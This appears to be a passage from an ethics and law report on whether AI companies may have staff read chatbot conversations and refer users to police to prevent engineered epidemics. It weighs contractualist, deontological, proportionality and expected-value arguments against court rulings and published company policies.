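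### Judging by prospects or outcomes

AI companies are never certain that opening a conversation will save someone. The philosopher Johann Frick developed a version of contractualism for such cases in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). On his "ex ante" view, people's complaints depend on their prospects at the time of the decision, rather than on how they eventually fare, as the "ex post" view holds.

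Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Judged ex post, by how each child ends up, the government should choose the first, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Judged ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, the second is better for everyone. Rüger values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, which gives each child an expected value of 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second. If the government chose the second, it could tell every child, including those who later die, that it had chosen what was best for them at the time.

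Reading conversations resembles the first vaccine because it imposes a smaller loss to remove a small risk of death. In the earlier example, it saved 20 lives a year on average, which lowers the annual risk of death for each of eight billion people by one in 400 million. If saving one expected life is worth $8.75 million, that reduction is worth about two cents a year to each person. A user who is certain to lose privacy that she values at more than two cents has a stronger complaint against reading than anyone who would be slightly safer has against forgoing it.

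However, most users face only a chance that an employee will read their conversations. If employees read those of one user in 1,000, the ex ante view discounts the loss from being read as well. The table uses the same figures, with a billion users, to show how large the loss to each person read would have to be to make reading unjustified. It leaves out running costs and any harm from scanning, and money is only a rough measure of a complaint.

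| Method | What it compares | Reading fails if the loss to each person read exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | All losses of privacy with all lives saved | $175 |
| Ex post | One person read with one possible victim | $87.50 |
| Ex ante, typical user | A 1 in 1,000 chance of being read with a slightly lower risk of death | $22 |
| Ex ante, user certain to be read | A certain loss with a slightly lower risk of death | 2 cents |

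The ex post row multiplies the victim's complaint by one in 100,000, the amount by which reading lowers the chance of an epidemic. This is one way to adapt the ex post view, which philosophers often illustrate with cases where someone is almost sure to die.

Whichever method a company uses, reading is unjustified on these figures if being read is as bad as losing $1,000. When the loss is smaller, the methods give different results, especially for people who can predict that software will flag them. Frick describes a third vaccine that cures 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 whom doctors can name in advance. About as many children die as with the second vaccine, but he considers the third much worse because some children have no chance from the start. A virologist whose work resembles a weapons project is in a similar but milder position. She is more likely to be flagged than the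 average user, so the company cannot justify the practice to her by citing the average user's prospects.

Rüger doubts that it should matter whether anyone can identify the victims. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. One shot would kill Zeta, whose box has ordinary glass, while 25 shots would hit the others' reinforced boxes, and the debris would lower each one's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. Under both versions of contractualism, a bystander should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of about 9.62 under the single shot and 9.52 under the 25. Frick's view now favors letting a hostage die. Rüger finds this absurd, since only the bystander's knowledge has changed, and recommends an amended ex post view.

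If he is right, a company cannot dismiss the future victims of an epidemic just because it doesn't know their names. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more sympathetic to ex ante reasoning and finds that it matches common intuitions in many cases of prevention, but he too doubts that it can supply a complete ethics of risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that Frick's cases are single, large decisions. Companies read conversations every year, but repetition alone doesn't alter the comparison much. Over 50 years, a typical user's chance of having a conversation read would rise to about 5%, and the reduction in her risk of death would grow by roughly the same factor, to one in eight million.

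### When enough lives are at stake

Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued that they may be. On his view, threshold deontology, some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences, unless the harm they would prevent is great enough to pass a threshold. For instance, an official might be forbidden to torture an innocent person to save two lives, but permitted to do so to save 1,000.

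The threshold for reading a conversation must be far lower than for torture. Most people would let the police read a stranger's diary if doing so were certain to save even one life. So a person can believe firmly in a right to privacy and still accept that it gives way when the alternative is an epidemic certain to kill two million people.

Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any threshold is arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible at 1,000 lives, it is hard to see what the thousandth person adds that the 999th did not. Thresholds also have perverse effects, since an official who is one life short of the threshold could make the torture permissible by putting another person in danger.

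A common reply is that vague boundaries can still be real, just as heaps of sand exist even though no exact number of grains makes one. This explains why the threshold has no precise location, but not why lives that previously had no effect should suddenly decide the matter. Moore's defenders could make the threshold rise gradually with the seriousness of the wrong, but their view would then come closer to the weighing of harms and benefits that it was meant to limit. The arbitrariness may matter less for an AI company, because its reviewers need a threshold to decide which dangers justify opening a conversation, just as drivers need a speed limit even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

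Uncertainty is a greater difficulty, because examples like the torture case assume that disaster will follow unless someone acts. A company could multiply the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them, so that a one in 100,000 chance of saving two million people counts the same as saving 20. That may be enough to override a modest right. But the same method is open to Pascal's mugging, because a large enough disaster would override the right however unlikely it was. The company could instead require that disaster be more likely than not. Reading would easily fail that test, but so would an intrusion that removed a one in ten chance of a million deaths, so the test seems far too strict.

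The answer also depends on whether the company judges the readings together or separately. In the example, employees read the conversations of a million people a year and save 20 lives, or one for every 50,000 people. The policy as a whole might reach a low threshold, but no individual reading comes close. Defenders of the right have good reason to judge the readings separately, because each user holds her own right and the company owes her a justification that concerns her.

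On that approach, a company needs evidence about the particular user. If an unusually reliable flag meant a one in 100 chance that she was preparing to start an epidemic, reading her conversation could be justified even though reading a random one was not. Many philosophers think that a person whose right is overridden is still owed something, such as an explanation or compensation. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users about a referral once the danger has passed, unless telling them would cause further risk or obstruct an investigation.

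### Whether users have agreed

Companies can answer the charge of trespass more simply by saying that users accepted the terms of service. If that consent is valid, an employee who reads a conversation violates no right, and the company doesn't need to cite the number of lives at stake to justify the reading.

Every provider examined in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reserves the right to have people read conversations. Of these, only Google's Gemini warns users in the interface not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports "structural opacity" at five large chatbot services, though not widespread abuse. A user who has seen a clear warning may have agreed to human review, but that is harder to say of someone who clicked past a long document.

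Even careful readers would struggle to work out what they had accepted. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators judge six companies' policies on eight points each. The evaluators shared detailed guidelines but disagreed on seven of the 48 judgments. None of the companies disclosed which facts would lead to a referral. Users can perhaps agree to let an employee read their words, but they can hardly give informed consent to a referral when they don't know what would cause it.

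Consent also means little if a person cannot reasonably refuse. In *Chatrie*, the majority rejected the government's argument that users had chosen to share their locations because only about a third of Google's current account holders had turned the feature on. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and failed to explain how often it recorded their locations. The majority added that almost everything people do on a phone requires them to opt in to something, and that ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing private information that companies may freely pass to the government.

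A chatbot is still easier to give up than a phone. A novelist can research an epidemic in a library, and someone with the right equipment can run a freely available model on her own computer, where no company sees the text. But an employee whose manager expects her to use a chatbot has less choice, and changing providers won't help if they all reserve the right to read conversations. Her acceptance of the terms is weaker evidence of consent than the novelist's.

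Nozick's theory would probably allow a company to offer a chatbot on the condition that employees may read everything, provided it said so openly and people could decline. The objection from rights is then strongest against a government that requires every provider to read conversations, because users could not refuse. Richards is less willing to leave the matter to contract. He points out that courts already refuse to enforce some grossly unfair bargains between companies and consumers, and suggests updating such rules because companies now know so much about their customers.

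Even a user who understands the terms and freely accepts them can waive only her own right, and people often write to chatbots about their partners, patients and friends. If a woman asks Claude how to support a friend who has had an abortion, a reviewer who opens the conversation reads about the friend's abortion without the friend's consent.

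## The case for reading only when it is proportionate

A right to privacy can limit what a company does without being absolute. Supporters of the third position accept that preventing catastrophic misuse may justify an intrusion, but they require each intrusion to pass a four-step test: it must pursue a legitimate aim, be suited to that aim, be necessary for it, and not do more harm than good. In their view, even a grave danger does not excuse failure at any step. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) applied this test to a mass search for terrorists by the state.

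An AI company can apply the same steps to its own conduct. One example is a narrow practice in which software scans all conversations for requests for help with pathogen enhancement, and employees read the conversations it flags.

### The four steps

Preventing a deliberate epidemic is plainly a legitimate aim, but it is harder to decide which benefits may count in favour of reading. In *An Eye for an Eye*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish (2015) draws on Thomas Hurka's work on the ethics of war. The Second World War revived the American economy, but Hurka does not count this in the war's favour, because no country may kill people for economic gain. Macnish likewise counts only benefits connected with the reason for the surveillance. Deterring other plotters would therefore count in favour of a scan for pathogen enhancement, but learning something commercially useful about customers would not.

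He also leaves out crimes the watchers might find by chance. A burglar could turn out to be a terrorist, but if the police have no evidence of this, they can't use the possibility to justify watching him. Otherwise they could justify watching almost anyone. So a company that opens a virologist's conversation to look for a weapon can't strengthen its case by saying the reviewer might come across fraud.

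The suitability test is easy to pass. The German judges asked only whether a measure helps to achieve its aim, and a search can pass even if it affects many people and seldom produces anything useful. Scanning would pass if it sometimes exposed a plotter, though how often it could do so depends on the share of users who are plotters and the number of false positives.

The third step, necessity, is to check whether a gentler measure would work as well. Macnish imagines a superstitious man who is trying to kill him but would stop if he heard the word "abracadabra" three times. Killing the attacker would be proportionate to the threat but unnecessary.

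Several measures are less intrusive than reading conversations. A model can refuse a dangerous request without anyone reading it, although users can sometimes get around refusals with jailbreaks. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders, which may stop an attacker who got help from a chatbot no company monitors. Verified access reserves the most sensitive help for scientists whose identity and institution the AI company has checked. These scientists give up some anonymity, but no employee has to read their work.

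Under the German judges' test, these measures make reading unnecessary only if they would be equally effective. Reading therefore passes if it would stop even a few attackers whom the other measures miss, as a referral might. The test is more useful for limiting who reads which conversations. If software can block a request by itself, the company needs a further reason to show the conversation to an employee.

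The last step is to weigh the harm against the gain. In 2008, Poole council in England followed a family for two weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The council had a legitimate aim and a method that could achieve it, but critics thought the intrusion was far too great for a dispute about a school place.

Macnish counts every harm that the watchers can reasonably foresee, including slow ones, such as growing distrust of anyone who objects to being watched. He gives less weight to the privacy of people who have brought suspicion on themselves. A woman building a bomb at home still has an interest in her privacy, but the harm a wiretap does to it counts for less than the same harm to her neighbour's. The virologist has done nothing wrong, so her loss of privacy counts in full.

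How much the reviewer sees also matters. Macnish thinks it is more intrusive to hear a suspected terrorist talk to his lover than to hear him discuss the bomb. By the same reasoning, an employee should read the exchange about the virus but not the user's questions about her marriage. But OpenAI's reviewers have good reason to look at the surrounding conversation and past behaviour, as they do, because a reviewer who sees less is more likely to mistake a vaccine researcher for an attacker.

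When a case is too close to call, Macnish favours a presumption against surveillance, though he admits this is controversial. Human review for pathogens may be such a case, since forecasters disagree widely about the risk. He argues that a more permissive rule would allow harms that caution could have prevented. But an epidemic is also a preventable harm, so his argument does not clearly favour either side. Cheon and colleagues argue more convincingly that the burden of proof belongs on the company, because it changes how the conversation is used and it alone knows how its detection works.

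Under this test, modest evidence could justify a scan that looks only for pathogen enhancement and keeps nothing unless it finds some, because such a scan intrudes little on each user. Human review, however, exposes particular people, most of them innocent, so the company would have to show that its flags are reasonably accurate and that its reviewers can tell an attacker from a scientist.

Macnish's *Justifying Surveillance* lists eight principles, including that the correct authority must carry out the surveillance. The four-step test has no such requirement, and at an AI company the people who decide whether reading is necessary work for the company that does the reading. Judges have more practice than these employees in assessing claims of grave danger from people who want to conduct surveillance.

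### The German search for sleepers

After it emerged that some of the perpetrators of the 11 September 2001 attacks had lived in Germany, police forces across the country began looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they act. In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a court ordered universities and registration offices to hand over data, and the police received about 5.2 million records. They searched these by computer for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain countries, then sent the 11,004 matches to the federal police for further checks. When judges ruled on the search in 2006, it had not identified any sleepers anywhere in the country.

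A Moroccan student challenged the order and won. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the search had a legitimate aim and was suitable and necessary in principle, but found it disproportionate because it affected a huge number of people who had done nothing to prompt it. The court held that the police may run such a search only when there is a specific danger, meaning that facts about the particular case make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. The persistent threat of terrorism since 2001 did not meet this standard, but facts showing that someone was preparing an attack would have.

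The majority let the required probability fall as the possible harm grows, but held that even for the gravest dangers "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with". Judge Haas, who dissented, relied on what she called reverse proportionality, which means that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be. Without a lower limit, this becomes the expected-value argument. The majority's limit resembles the one in threshold deontology, except that it sets a minimum for the evidence instead of for the number of lives.

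Haas also argued that searching more people does not make a search worse, because each person suffers only their own intrusion. Scanlon's followers object to adding up small losses for the same reason. The majority counted everyone, partly because people who feel watched may stop acting freely, which harms a democracy as well as the individuals.

By the majority's standard, the general worry that somebody may use a chatbot to start an epidemic would not allow the German state to order a search of everyone's conversations. But scanning for pathogen enhancement differs from the police search for sleepers, which looked for people with a certain religion and background and treated ordinary behaviour as a reason for suspicion. The judges regarded a search for people who give themselves away by unusual behaviour as fundamentally different, and asking for help to enhance a virus is unusual. On the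 other hand, a chatbot conversation can be far more intimate than the names, ages and fields of study that the police examined. Even Haas contrasted the police search, which took seconds, with surveillance of what people say to each other.

### Time limits and safeguards in Europe

European Union law allows broader searches, but attaches conditions. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive, which made telephone and internet companies keep data about their customers' communications. The court ruled that the intrusion was wide-ranging and serious, and that lawmakers had not limited it to what was strictly necessary (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*).

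Several governments complained that they had lost a tool they needed against terrorism. The EU's Court of Justice partly met this complaint in *La Quadrature du Net*, which it summarised in *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020). It repeated that a state may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data as a routine precaution, but it set out how much further a state may go as the danger becomes more serious or more specific.

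| Situation | What the state may require |
|---|---|
| Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Storage of data about selected groups or places, for a limited time |
| A serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" | Storage and automated analysis of all users' data, for a limited time |
| Valid reason to suspect a particular person of involvement in terrorism | Collection of that person's data in real time |

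A court or an independent body with binding powers must review an order to store everyone's data, and must normally approve real-time collection beforehand. *La Quadrature* is more permissive than the German ruling because a foreseeable threat to the nation can justify using software to analyse everyone's data, even when nobody is under suspicion. The commentator Juraj Sajfert, quoted in Statewatch's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU*, called *La Quadrature* "a major step back in the Court's data retention jurisprudence".

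The time limit may offer little protection when the threat is engineered pathogens, because a government can extend the order for as long as the threat persists, and the knowledge needed to enhance a virus will not go away. The judges also considered only data about when and where people communicated, and did not approve software that analyses everything people write.

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, did consider the content of messages in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception by the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The court held that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but that the intrusion grows as the process moves from collection to automated searching, then to examination by an analyst, and finally to storage and sharing. It required safeguards at every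 stage. It found that the British system violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception, and because warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use.

AI companies follow much the same sequence, so the ruling supports judging scanning, human review and referral separately. An equivalent safeguard would require someone outside the company to approve the categories its software looks for. The company could not then quietly add shoplifting to a scan it had justified by the danger of epidemics.

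### Searches by companies and by the state

Under American constitutional law, the police generally need a warrant if their actions count as a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police carry out a search when they obtain days or months of location records from a suspect's phone company. According to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), courts applying *Carpenter* consider how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid creating them. Conversations with AI can reveal intimate thoughts directly, but people choose what to type, so users' weakest argument was that they could not avoid creating the data. The majority in *Chatrie* has since strengthened that argument by refusing to treat opting in to a phone feature as giving up privacy.

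*Chatrie* also shows how American law differs from a balancing test. The government argued that two hours of location data were too little to count as a search. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the majority replied, "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". A brief intrusion is still a search, and the lower courts must decide whether the warrant was good enough. The article adds that the ruling may affect warrants that require Google to identify who typed certain search terms. A police demand for the name of every user who asked Claude about a particular virus would raise the same problem.

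None of this restrains a company that reads conversations on its own initiative. Under the private search doctrine, the Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private parties, unless officials have sufficiently encouraged or joined in the search. Appeals courts have relied on the doctrine to uphold the duty to report child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Rosenow*, one court reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remain free not to search.

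Oddly, under this doctrine, users could challenge a scan for pathogen enhancement under the Fourth Amendment if Congress ordered AI companies to run it, but not if a company ran the same scan voluntarily. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring companies only to report what they find, but de Mello Barreto warns that some companies might then choose not to look.

Congress has also required companies to keep records that might help the police. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks record their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Its requirements covered particular kinds of transaction and had a clear connection with fighting crime, and officials still needed legal process to obtain the records.

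These reasons overlap with the European tests of necessity and balance. A duty to keep only flagged conversations about pathogen enhancement would come closer to meeting those tests than a duty to keep all conversations. But conversations can be much more revealing than bank records, so de Mello Barreto suggests they may need stronger protection, including limits on how the police use them.

### Eight criteria for a referral

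American law lets a company refer a conversation to the police without asking a judge. Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria to fill this gap. A referral that fails a "required" criterion cannot be justified. One that fails a "presumptive" criterion can be justified only if it falls under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Meeting a "recommended" criterion protects users better, but a referral can be justified without it.

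| Criterion | Condition | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The conversation points to serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to occur | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgment | A person decides on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published the factors that decide a case | Required |
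| Appropriate recipient | The police receive only cases of risk to others, not of self-harm | Recommended |
| Minimisation | The company discloses what kinds of information it hands over, and hands over no more than necessary | Required |
| Later use | The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the person who wrote it | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | The company publishes its procedures beforehand, and tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed | Required before; recommended after |

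To decide how binding each criterion should be, Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the exception for serious threats in the health-privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm, so they made severity a required criterion. They made an identifiable victim a presumptive criterion because only California's rules require one.

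The strength given to each condition rests partly on the comparison and partly on the authors' own moral judgments, as the paper acknowledges. All three sets of rules demand imminence in some form, which suggests making it required. The paper makes it presumptive because a strict rule would miss people who are clearly preparing an attack but have not revealed when. It also requires human review and published factors, although none of the three sets of rules does.

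No company has published the factors that decide a case. If publishing them is a condition of a justified referral, none of the six companies can currently justify referring anyone, even someone who has announced that he will release a virus tomorrow. It would be more sensible to treat publication as a duty that a company owes to all its users. A company that neglected this duty would be at fault, but could still be right to call the police.

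### What the companies disclose

To compare the criteria with company policy, Cheon and colleagues collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and documents on government requests in October 2026. They analysed 27 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three authors independently judged each company on the first six criteria and on both halves of notice. They left out later use, which is the state's responsibility.

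All three evaluators agreed on 40 of the 48 judgments, or 83%. They then adopted a rule that a document specifically about referral takes priority over a general privacy policy, and reconsidered the seven judgments it affected. Agreement rose to 41, or 85%, and the majority decided the rest. The evaluators agreed completely on imminence, targets and human judgment, but on minimisation they agreed about only three of the six companies. Because they all used the same guidelines, the percentages show that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right.

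None of the companies states which of its documents takes priority. OpenAI's narrow standard for referral depends on which one does. If the general privacy policies prevail, no company limits referral to imminent risks to life or physical safety.

No company requires an identifiable target under either reading. Five do not rule out sending a conversation about self-harm to the police. Five promise to tell users when a government requests their data, and Google and Meta promise to tell them later if an emergency prevented earlier notice, but no company promises to tell users when it makes a referral itself.

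The audit covers only what companies publish, and their staff may follow stricter rules in private. But the four-step test works only if someone can check each step. An outsider can't judge whether a referral was necessary without knowing what would have led the company to decide against it.

### Slow plans and unnamed victims

Imminence and an identifiable target are fairly good criteria for shootings. The woman in Florida named a sheriff's office and wrote that she had a new gun. But even for shootings, strictly requiring imminence can leave a real threat unreported. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, because it had found no credible and imminent plan. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations and its staff had reviewed them, so the outcome depended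 on the standard for referral.

The difficulty is greater with pathogens, because an attacker may be months from harming anyone and doesn't need to choose a victim, since an epidemic spreads to people he has never heard of. A reviewer could call the whole population the target, but then the target criterion would no longer exclude anything. Applied strictly, the two criteria would prevent a company from reporting the danger that supporters of reading cite most often.

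Cheon and colleagues' proposed exception is meant for cases like this, although their examples are obtaining a weapon and scouting a location. It allows a referral without a known date or target if the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and if a person has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out.

The exception seems to give the right result in two different cases. It would cover a man who tells a chatbot that he wants to kill as many people as possible, describes the laboratory equipment he has bought, and asks how to make influenza spread more easily, if a reviewer judged that he had a realistic chance of success. He would not need to have named a date or a victim. The exception would not cover an angry teenager who writes that he will release a plague but has no equipment or training. The company could warn him or restrict his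 account instead.

The scientists who asked Claude about chikungunya are a harder case. The exception would not allow a referral based on their request alone, because nothing in it established an intent to attack. If they were doing honest research, that is the correct result. But a skilled attacker could send the same request and would have every reason to hide his purpose. The exception may therefore miss some of the most capable attackers while catching those careless enough to reveal their plans.

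Dropping the requirement of intent would be worse, because the company would end up reporting virologists for means and preparations that are part of their ordinary work. The German standard suggests a middle course. It requires specific facts that make harm sufficiently likely, but it doesn't require a confession or imminent harm. The judges recognised that requiring imminence would usually make the search come too late. If a user lied about where she worked and then asked how to get past a DNA supplier's checks, those facts could justify a referral even though she never said what the virus was for.

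A slow plan also weakens the usual reason for acting without a judge. A plan that will take another six months may not qualify for the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. The Act also allows a provider to disclose messages it came across inadvertently that appear to concern a crime, but a company that scans for such messages on purpose would have difficulty claiming it found them by accident. If the Act applies to chatbots, the company might have to rely on the consent in its terms of service.

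The company could use the extra time to suspend the user's access, ask for proof of where she works, and put the case to a judge or another independent body before the police see the conversation. She might switch to another company's model in the meantime, but the suspension would at least stop this one from helping her.

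## Whether tiny probabilities of catastrophe can carry the argument

Without a minimum probability, Judge Haas's reverse proportionality and the expected-value argument would both justify almost any intrusion if the possible outcome were terrible enough. Some philosophers see this as a reason to reject expected-value reasoning. Their objection applies to reading conversations only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny, which depends partly on whether a company considers one conversation or all of them.

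### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, in return for a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting ten times his money back at about one in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 20,000 livres, 2,000 times the wallet's contents, but Pascal thinks this payment much less likely because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

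The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep his promise. But the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, so the offer is worth 100 days on average, while the money in the wallet is worth only one. Pascal can't find a mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

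Pascal loses the argument because the mugger can increase the promised reward faster than Pascal's probability of receiving it falls. When the mugger offered money, a bigger promise was also less believable. By the time the mugger offers happy days, Pascal has committed himself to a single probability that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises, and he values each extra day as much as the last. Every quantity in the story is finite, so Pascal can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting infinite rewards. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem earlier.

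Philosophers call a willingness to accept such offers fanaticism. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) defines it as the view that a chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome is good enough. For example, a donor might choose between preventing one death from malaria and funding research with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making countless blissful lives possible in the far future. If the number of lives is large enough, a fanatic would fund the research and let the person die. By the same reasoning, if there is no limit to how bad a loss can be, a tiny chance of a large enough loss outweighs privacy, money and every other ordinary consideration.

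But an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. At the odds Pascal gave the mugger, even the deaths of all eight billion people alive would amount to less than a millionth of an expected death. The loss becomes almost limitless only if it includes people who would otherwise have lived in the future. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of 10²⁴ such people. By that estimate, reading a conversation would be worth as much as saving a life if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10²⁴.

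*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who tries to get a free pint by appealing to the slight chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity, instead of claiming magical powers. Someone who would read AI conversations because of the slightest chance of extinction reasons similarly and can be accused of fanaticism. That accusation is much weaker against someone who multiplies two million deaths by a forecaster's estimate of their probability and compares the result with the downsides of reading the conversations.

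### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends avoiding fanaticism by treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. With a cutoff of one in a million, for instance, Pascal would dismiss the mugger's claim and keep his wallet. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes make choices that very probably leave them "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

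Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why such a rule has a drawback. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket for an unimaginably long life has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and its owner dies shortly afterwards.

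Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends every trade. They call it timid if it rejects a trade at some point because no increase in the reward, however large, would make up for a tiny fall in its probability. The only other option is to say that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They show that every theory has at least one of these three features, and that the same problem arises for bad outcomes.

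A cutoff makes a theory timid and gives odd results for probabilities close to it. If the cutoff is one in a million, a company would have to care more about a single death just above that probability than about the death of everyone alive just below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore unlikely events become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A company that ignored a danger of one in two million would see no benefit in reducing it to one in two billion.

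The result also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose an epidemic has a 1% chance of happening this year. The chance that it starts in a particular one of 1,000 cities on a particular day is about one in 37 million. If a company applied the cutoff to each combination of city and day separately, it would ignore the whole 1%.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a repair they call tail discounting. It ranks a choice's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties, so dividing an epidemic by city no longer causes it to be ignored. But the strange results near the cutoff remain. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either leads back to something like fanaticism or makes preferences circular.

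Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. But the value of helping people today might then depend on events nobody can affect, because past events could already have brought the total value close to the limit. A company might have to find out how many people suffered in ancient Egypt to know how much a modern epidemic matters. Wilkinson finds such consequences harder to accept than fanaticism. He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

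Wilkinson's evidence about jurors is a good reason not to rely on intuition alone, but it doesn't show that Pascal should hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. A company can leave that question open if the probabilities relevant to its decision are well above any plausible cutoff for ignoring small probabilities.

### One conversation or the whole policy

With capable AI available, the main central estimates of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic range from about 0.1% to 1.5%. In Righetti's model, more capable AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the risk, or about one in 120. To apply this to a single conversation, suppose a billion people each have 100 conversations a year, and software flags 100,000 of those conversations. Suppose also that the flagged conversations carry all the added risk and that reading them removes 1% of it.

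| Event | Probability | With a cutoff of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| An average conversation leads to an epidemic | 1 in 12 trillion | Ignored |
| A flagged conversation leads to an epidemic | 1 in 12 million | Ignored |
| AI leads to an epidemic this year | 1 in 120 | Counted |
| Reading prevents an epidemic this year | 1 in 12,000 | Counted |

A company that applied the cutoff to each conversation would ignore every one and conclude that it faced no risk. If it applied the same cutoff to the whole year, it would count the full risk, even though the users and the danger are the same.

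*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses seat belts to show why it is a mistake to ignore small risks one decision at a time. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million chance of death, so driving one mile carries about a one in 500 million chance. A driver who ignored chances below one in 100 million, and considered each mile separately, would never wear a seat belt. Yet the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100. The essay recommends judging the habit of wearing a belt instead of each mile, and reports that Monton also wants people to evaluate repeated decisions together.

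A reader's comment under *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that this works less well across different people. A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt today may use the same excuse tomorrow, but one donor's choice has little influence on other donors. An AI company is more like the driver, since it sets one rule that its software applies to every conversation.

We should therefore look at the policy as a whole when deciding whether the danger is large enough to consider. The last row of the table, which gives the chance that reading makes a difference, is the one that matters.

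On these assumptions, the chance is one in 12,000 each year, which is small but far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers even one in 100,000 too high a cutoff for ignoring a risk. An online encyclopedia entry titled *Pascal's mugging* compares work on unlikely catastrophes to voting, which few people consider fanatical even though each voter has only a slight chance of changing the result.

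Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives a more general reason to judge decisions together. He argues that almost everyone considering a long series of decisions would want the person making them to choose the option with the highest expected value each time. This is most persuasive when the series is long enough for good and bad luck to even out, as it is for an insurer with thousands of customers. Reading conversations would prevent an average of one epidemic every 12,000 years. The chance that it prevents any over 50 years is about one in 240, so a company that adopts the policy is still betting on a very unlikely outcome.

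If the company judges the policy as a whole by adding up a billion small contributions to safety, it must also add up a billion small losses of privacy, even though each reading may do little harm. Judging the whole policy rather than each reading also doesn't address the objection that the company owes each user her own justification.

### When nobody knows the probability

The table makes the probabilities look more certain than they are. They rest on expert judgement, because nobody has yet caused an epidemic with the help of AI and there is no frequency to measure. The record so far barely helps to choose between the estimates, since four years without an epidemic would be 99.4% likely if the annual chance were 0.15% and 96% likely if it were 1%.

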